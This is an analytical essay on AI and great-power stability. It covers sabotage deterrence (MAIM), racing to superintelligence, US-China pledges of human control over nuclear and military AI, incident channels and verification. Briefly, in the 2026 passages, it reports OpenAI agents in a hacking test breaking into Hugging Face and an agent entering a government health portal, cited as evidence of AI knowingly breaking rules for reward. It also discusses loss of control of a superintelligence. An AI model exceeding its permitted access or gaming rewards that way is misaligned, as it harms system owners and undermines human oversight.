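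Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if threats do not stop a race, a country expecting sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it ignores every warning, its rivals will at least know what it intends. However, a government may also harden its data centres because it fears theft or a preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, but this would require each country to keep its most valuable technology easy to attack and easier to steal.

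### Could sabotage lead to nuclear war?

In their reply to the March 2025 proposal, Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity but have evidence too poor to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to rash attacks, but say the race for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They propose talks about red lines, inspections and a known ladder of responses, so that a government would have other options to try before a missile strike.

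That reply is right about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't show that announcing a policy of sabotage reduces it. A declared escalation ladder could reassure a government that its rival would start with cyberattacks, or it could lead the government to suspect a cyberattack whenever a training run failed. Delaney notes that AI facilities are closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on them could seem much larger than the attacker intended. For instance, a strike on a data centre that also served an air-defence network might look like preparation for a wider war.

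Sabotage is probably safest for the attacker when nobody can trace it. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that threats of retaliation do little to deter a government that expects to stay hidden, although an operation small enough to hide may not achieve much. Hendrycks and Khoja do not see secrecy as an obstacle to deterrence, because the risk of sabotage from an unknown source can deter a project. But the victim will still want to know who was responsible, and may guess wrong. Russia has a weaker AI industry than China, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason to use sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete. The United States could therefore retaliate against China for a Russian attack.

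Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and gives each a rough probability. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15. The estimates are only his judgement, but they show that the argument as a whole can be unlikely to hold even if each step is more likely than not.

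### Mazarr's resilient equilibrium

Mazarr would drop the threat of sabotage. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** Each would watch the other's progress closely, and look for signs of misuse or of AI escaping control.
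- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it never fell far enough behind to act out of desperation.
- **Resilience.** This is the centrepiece. Each country would disperse and protect its AI facilities, strengthen its cybersecurity and prepare its society to cope with disruption.

Resilience would make a preventive attack less tempting. In the earlier example, missile strikes were worth 72 to leaders who were 90 per cent sure that a rival's project would lead to domination. If dispersal cut the strikes' chance of success from 80 to 20 per cent, they would be worth 18, below their expected cost of 40. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* and propose to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

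The transition to resilience could be dangerous, because a rival that expects data centres to be much better protected in two years has a reason to attack them now. Continued investment is also hard to distinguish from racing, since each country will want enough of a lead to feel safe. Mazarr admits that the value of a promise not to attack depends on trust.

His strategy depends above all on the view that no country will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to turn into products and weapons. He predicted that a series of smaller but serious incidents, in which people misused AI or the AI itself caused harm, would begin before then, possibly within months.

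Events in 2026 have so far fitted this prediction fairly well. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to earn a reward. The break-in was alarming, but it did not give one country power over another. Golden Dome's budget troubles also fit his view that advantages take years to arrive.

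Other evidence from 2026 is less comforting. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this may be the early stage of an intelligence explosion. Steady progress until now does not rule out a dangerous lead later, because a lead of the same length puts a country further ahead when research is faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom they quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. The lead might not last long if the rival could steal the models or copy the methods. Mazarr's assumption has held up so far, but it has not yet been tested with AI doing most of the research.

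Uneven progress could also frighten a rival more than Mazarr allows. A large lead in finding submarines might be enough to threaten a nuclear deterrent, or might seem to be, even without superintelligence in every field.

### Is a faster race safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the years before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. Kreps therefore argues that a quicker, more open path to AGI could be more stable than a slow, secretive one. She also hopes AGI itself would help, because governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might look to the other side, and even rivals with separate systems could agree on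 common methods for testing them.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the race is the problem. He writes in the same collection that competition already leads companies to take less care. Some used to hold back a finished model for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often got only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Brundage fears that the same pressure on governments could lead to a preventive war, or to a "flash war" in which automated systems escalate before people can stop them.

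They disagree about whether racing would raise the yearly risk of war enough to cancel the benefit of a shorter uncertain period. Suppose the chance of war is 2 per cent a year. The total risk is then 33 per cent over 20 years and only 10 per cent over five, which supports Kreps. But if racing raises the yearly risk to 8 per cent, the five-year total is 34 per cent, slightly more than the risk over 20 years at the lower rate.

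The outcome therefore depends on whether a race can be both fast and open. Kreps assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, but she acknowledges that a country that opens up alone may lose out to one that doesn't. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make governments more secretive, and Brundage's examples suggest that companies in a hurry cut back on the kind of outside testing that Kreps would rely on. Her case for openness is strong, but her case for speed is weaker because governments usually want speed to get ahead of a rival, which gives them little reason to show their progress.

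Their timetables also differ. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so even her faster race could leave time for new institutions. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on them, better and more cheaply. If he is right, governments will have very little time to build the shared systems she describes.

### Three ways to lose

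According to Rendall and colleagues, a country that races to superintelligence risks losing to its rival, provoking a war, and building an AI that nobody controls.

It is unclear whether fear of losing an AI race would lead to war. Many policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a clash more likely, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

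The third danger changes the argument about prevention. In most arms races, a country that falls behind can at least expect its rival to control its own weapons. In an AI race, even the winner might lose control of its AI, and with it everything else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a risk above 10 per cent of losing control rather than lose the race. The overall risk grows with the number of projects. If five projects each ran an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 41 per cent.

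No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on AI safety. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would make accidents less likely, but it would not remove the fear of domination and could increase it by making a rival's project more likely to succeed.

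### Do leaders think this way?

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it arrives or what it can do. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. In the example at the start of this case, an intelligence report raised the leaders' estimate of the chance of domination from 30 to 90 per cent, and they would have reacted the same way if the report had been wrong.

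He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. The American government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by promising spectacular results, and foreign intelligence services can read those promises too. Warnings about superintelligence can also increase the risk of sabotage, since a leader who takes them seriously may be more willing to attack a rival's AI programme, as well as being more careful with AI at home.

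Mueller doubts that AI will make deterrence fail. Major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious, and China may have no wish to stop American progress. It could let American companies do the expensive early work, then copy the results with the help of spying and put them to better use. Sabotage would interfere with that plan.

American leaders talk about AI as a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will stay ahead of China. These statements express a desire to win but contain no threat to attack a rival's laboratories. The government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips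 to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the other.

There is less evidence of such thinking in China. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a moment of sudden defeat. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

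Hendrycks and Khoja expect security officials in both countries to understand the stakes, and point out that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks is already part of their job. That is a good reason to think some of the tools for sabotage exist, but it is weak evidence that a president would use them to stop a research project. Public statements could also make sabotage seem less likely than it is, because a government planning it covertly would have good reason to keep quiet.

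## Pledges of human control and the US-China talks

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no agreement, but each government included the promise in its own account of the meeting. The promise was a modest step towards strategic stability in the broad sense. It could also help crisis stability if it made either government less afraid that a machine on the other side would start a war.

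### How much does a person have to decide?

Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could still detect an apparent attack, estimate how likely it was to be real, choose the targets and write the president's briefing. It could also do all of Stanislav Petrov's job, because in 1983 he had to decide what to report, not whether to launch.

The United States had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to start or end nuclear use (Saalman, 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). "Informing" could include assessing a warning, although the US government decides for itself which actions are critical.

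Officials and scholars use several similar phrases for the human role. "Human in the loop" means a person must act before the system can proceed. "Human control" is vaguer, and a government could claim to have it because a person set the rules in advance. "Meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Its supporters usually want the person to have enough information and time to judge, and a real chance to refuse. The table applies the three phrases to two invented cases.

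| Phrase | A president approves a launch within two minutes, having seen only the software's conclusion | A leader switches on automatic retaliation, and it fires a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Met | Not met, because nobody approves the launch itself |
| Human control | Met | Arguable, because a person chose the conditions |
| Meaningful human control | Probably not met | Probably not met |

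The United States uses another standard for conventional weapons, "human judgement" over the use of force. Saalman points out that this could cause confusion over weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. A bomber crew using the same software might work under one standard on a nuclear mission and the other on a conventional mission.

### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

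The table compares the public positions of seven nuclear-armed states. The entries for the United States, China and India draw mainly on Saalman.

| State | Public position | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions (2022) | Whether the policy will last, since the Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025 |
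| Britain and France | Joined the United States in a similar promise before the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Which actions are critical |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); human control over "relevant weapon systems" (2025) | What China means by human control, and which systems are relevant |
| Russia | Did not join the promises of 2022 or 2024 | How much the crew of Perimeter, its backup launch system, has to decide |
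| India | Human judgement and oversight are essential for autonomous weapons (2025) | Whether this applies to nuclear command, which officials are reluctant to discuss |
| North Korea | A 2022 law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system | Whether a machine or an officer would carry out the order |

China's wording has changed twice. At the United Nations in 2021, it called for human control of "relevant weapon systems". In 2024 it referred specifically to nuclear weapons, and in November 2025 it returned to the earlier phrase in a white paper on arms control. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change. The white paper doesn't withdraw the 2024 promise, and the broader phrase could easily include nuclear weapons. But the phrase could also cover only the weapons themselves and not the warning and command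 networks, where AI is more likely to cause trouble.

China and India have also not endorsed the declarations from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an international effort to agree on norms. Sixty-three countries endorsed the 2024 declaration.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command in late 2025, a non-binding text that more than 100 countries voted for. Supporters wanted human control and oversight of any nuclear command system that uses AI, and they wanted nuclear-armed states to declare publicly that such systems would not start a nuclear launch on their own. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution covered command, control and communications as a whole, so a government could object to its scope and still want humans to decide on any launch.

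### From a hotline to a summit

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of talks on AI in the United States. Donald Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed on that wording.

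The second round of talks had not taken place when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two governments had agreed to hold it on 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri's (2026) *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, was still proposing that future talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

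Expectations for the second round were fairly practical. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". More detailed Chinese hopes were described in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, including a common scale for grading risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one.

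The Shenzhen summit produced an oral understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government had put this in a written statement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems.

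If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers far more than the 2024 promise. But both governments published the 2024 promise, while the public knows of the new one mainly from a television interview with an American official. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do. A commander could approve each strike, or approve a whole campaign and let software choose the strikes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

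Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the trip, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The AI talks leave out Russia. At the three-way summit with Vladimir Putin, Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for all three countries, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The leaders announced no such mechanism. The Korea Times reported that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit declaration.

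### When should one side call the other?

The incident channel may prove more useful than the promises about human control because it deals with something that has already happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If an agent got into a Chinese network, Beijing might take it for an American attack. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, the models also mistook accidents for deliberate acts when nobody explained them.

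The two governments have yet to explain what counts as an incident and who will answer the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident that affected nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

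Even a prompt call may not reassure the government that receives it. In the earlier example of an intruder in a nuclear command network, the discovery raised the estimated chance of an attack from 10 to 53 per cent. Suppose the suspected government then calls to say that the intruder is a runaway AI agent. If it would make that call 90 per cent of the time when it was not planning an attack, and 60 per cent of the time when it was, the estimate falls only to 43 per cent, which is still above the 40 per cent at which some leaders in that example would strike first.

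Suppose the caller must also hand over technical records that let the victim find and remove every copy of the agent. A government planning an attack would rarely want to do that, because it would lose its access to the network. If it would call on those terms only 10 per cent of the time, and an innocent government still 90 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 11 per cent. But the records would also reveal a good deal about the sender's technology, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

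In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. The new channel could have a similar rule for AI, which would also require each country to report faults in its own warning software.

A communication channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two countries' defence ministers. A government that treats silence as a form of protest, or that needs days to agree on a reply, could leave an urgent call about an AI incident unanswered.

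### Why it is so hard to check

Until it ended in February 2026, New START gave American and Russian inspectors the right to visit missile bases and count the warheads on a missile. Confirming that a person controlled a launch would be much harder, because a command post with a human in the loop may have the same screens, chairs and buttons as one without. The only difference could be a line of code that lets the system continue if nobody presses the button within a minute.

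Inspectors could examine the program and record its cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, they could compute the hash again and compare the two. But a match would show only that the computer held the same program on both visits. The operators could connect the missiles to another computer after the inspectors left, or replace the program and restore the original before the next visit.

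Even with a complete copy of a neural network, inspectors might not know how it would respond to a rare event, such as the reflection that caused Oko's false alarm in 1983. No government would want to hand over a copy anyway, because a rival could use it to find which signals would trigger a false alarm and which attacks the network would miss.

The human role is no easier to verify. An inspector could watch an officer approve an order in an exercise but could not tell whether the officer would ever refuse one in a war. In 1958, Thomas Schelling pointed out the same limit on radar inspections.

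### The "dead zone" and an AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, both political scientists, extend the problem from nuclear command to military AI in general. In their contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses often work in the same way, so an inspector has to look closely to tell them apart. But AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection exposes a country's commercial and military secrets.

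Either difficulty alone might be manageable. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, but few countries have such plants, and inspectors can monitor them without learning much about the rest of the economy. Trucks are everywhere, but one carrying an intercontinental missile is usually easy to recognize. AI presents both difficulties, because the same model could plan deliveries for a supermarket and an army, and the company that runs it might have thousands of other customers.

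Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to make military AI easier to recognize before they try to limit it. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military systems. Members might put verifiable watermarks in their software, run military AI on distinct hardware, or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because they could charge governments more for systems that met the standard, keep access to valuable markets, and use public money to cover the cost of compliance.

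A cartel could be an ingenious way to avoid half of the problem, because it could change what inspectors have to look for. If every military system carried a mark, a rival could study the marked systems and leave civilian data centres alone. This approach would work best for products that companies sell to many armed forces, since exclusion from the market would be a real punishment.

Nuclear command is a much less promising case. A government can have its own engineers write the software, which leaves no outside seller to exclude, or copy a civilian model onto a classified computer without adding the mark. Even if 95 per cent of military systems carried the mark, the other 5 per cent would probably include the ones rivals most wanted to find. Such a cartel would also need American and Chinese companies to cooperate while Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing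 could easily see an American-led standard as another way to keep its companies out.

### What could a state actually observe?

Other proposals try to verify less, or to verify something easier. The table compares them with a bare pledge and the cartel.

| Proposal | What a rival could observe | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | Speeches, doctrine and published laws | What the software does |
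| AI cartel | Marks on declared military systems | Unmarked copies |
| Hardware guarantees | Signed records from declared chips; the size and power use of large data centres | Small systems on undeclared chips |
| Exchanges on testing | Test methods, and results for any model the rival can run itself | Classified models and their results |
| Failure notification | The message, and any traces in the rival's own networks | Failures that never leave the other country's systems |

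With hardware guarantees, a secure processor in the chip would record what kind of computation had run, such as training a very large model, and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner could not copy. Inspectors could then confirm, without seeing the model or the data, that a data centre had kept to a limit. The processor would have to resist tampering by a government with plenty of time and money, and both sides would have to trust whoever made it.

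This approach suits a limit on training the most advanced models much better than it suits a promise about nuclear launch. Training such a model might take 100,000 chips, which use over 100 megawatts and are hard to hide. A program that assesses warnings might run on a single server with eight chips. An inspector who accounted for 99.9 per cent of the 100,000 chips would still have missed 100, enough for 12 such servers.

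Exchanges on testing are easier to arrange, since neither side has to admit inspectors. Bessent's plan covers models before release, and most of these are commercial, but Chinese and American specialists could teach each other how to find dangerous behaviour. Each country could then privately apply the methods to its own military systems. A test that exposes overconfidence in a chatbot might also expose it in warning software. Both countries would be safer if either used such a test on its military systems, even though the other would not know.

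Failure notification gives each side more to check. If American defenders find a Chinese agent in a power company's network, they will know within days whether Beijing has reported it. Over several years they could compare the incidents they found with the reports they received, and trust the channel more if most of the incidents had been reported. A country might still build trust by reporting minor incidents faithfully, then keep quiet about a serious one.

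Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. If they are right, testing exchanges and notification are the most realistic options on the list, because both can start without a treaty or inspections.

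### What is a promise worth if nobody can check it?

A promise can change what happens inside the government that makes it. In December 2024 the US Congress wrote into law a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decision. An American official who wanted to automate those actions would have to get round that policy, and someone might object or tell Congress. A Chinese officer who opposed an automated system could quote Xi. Such objections could stop a dangerous project, though outsiders would probably never hear of them. A written promise also gives engineers a requirement to design for, if someone translates "human control" into steps that a crew can practise.

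The 2024 promise probably required little change from either government. The United States has little need for automated launch because of its submarines, and there is no sign that China was planning it. The ABM Treaty required a real sacrifice from both sides, and each could use satellites to look for cheating. The governments with the most to fear from the death of their leaders have promised less. Russia has the Perimeter launch system, and North Korea has passed a law calling for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system.

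In a crisis, human control also addresses only a small part of what leaders fear, because a person can order a first strike while keeping every promise in the table of national positions. Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, and 2 points of that reflect the fear of a machine launching on its own. Complete trust in the other side's promise would lower their estimate only to 28 per cent. Leaders who did not trust the promise would stay at 30, and those who suspected it was a cover for an automated system might go higher.

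Michael Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack a rival's AI programme also depends on trust, but a country would notice a missile strike on its data centre. A broken promise of human control might be discovered only after a launch, and even then the country attacked might not be able to tell whether a person had given the order.
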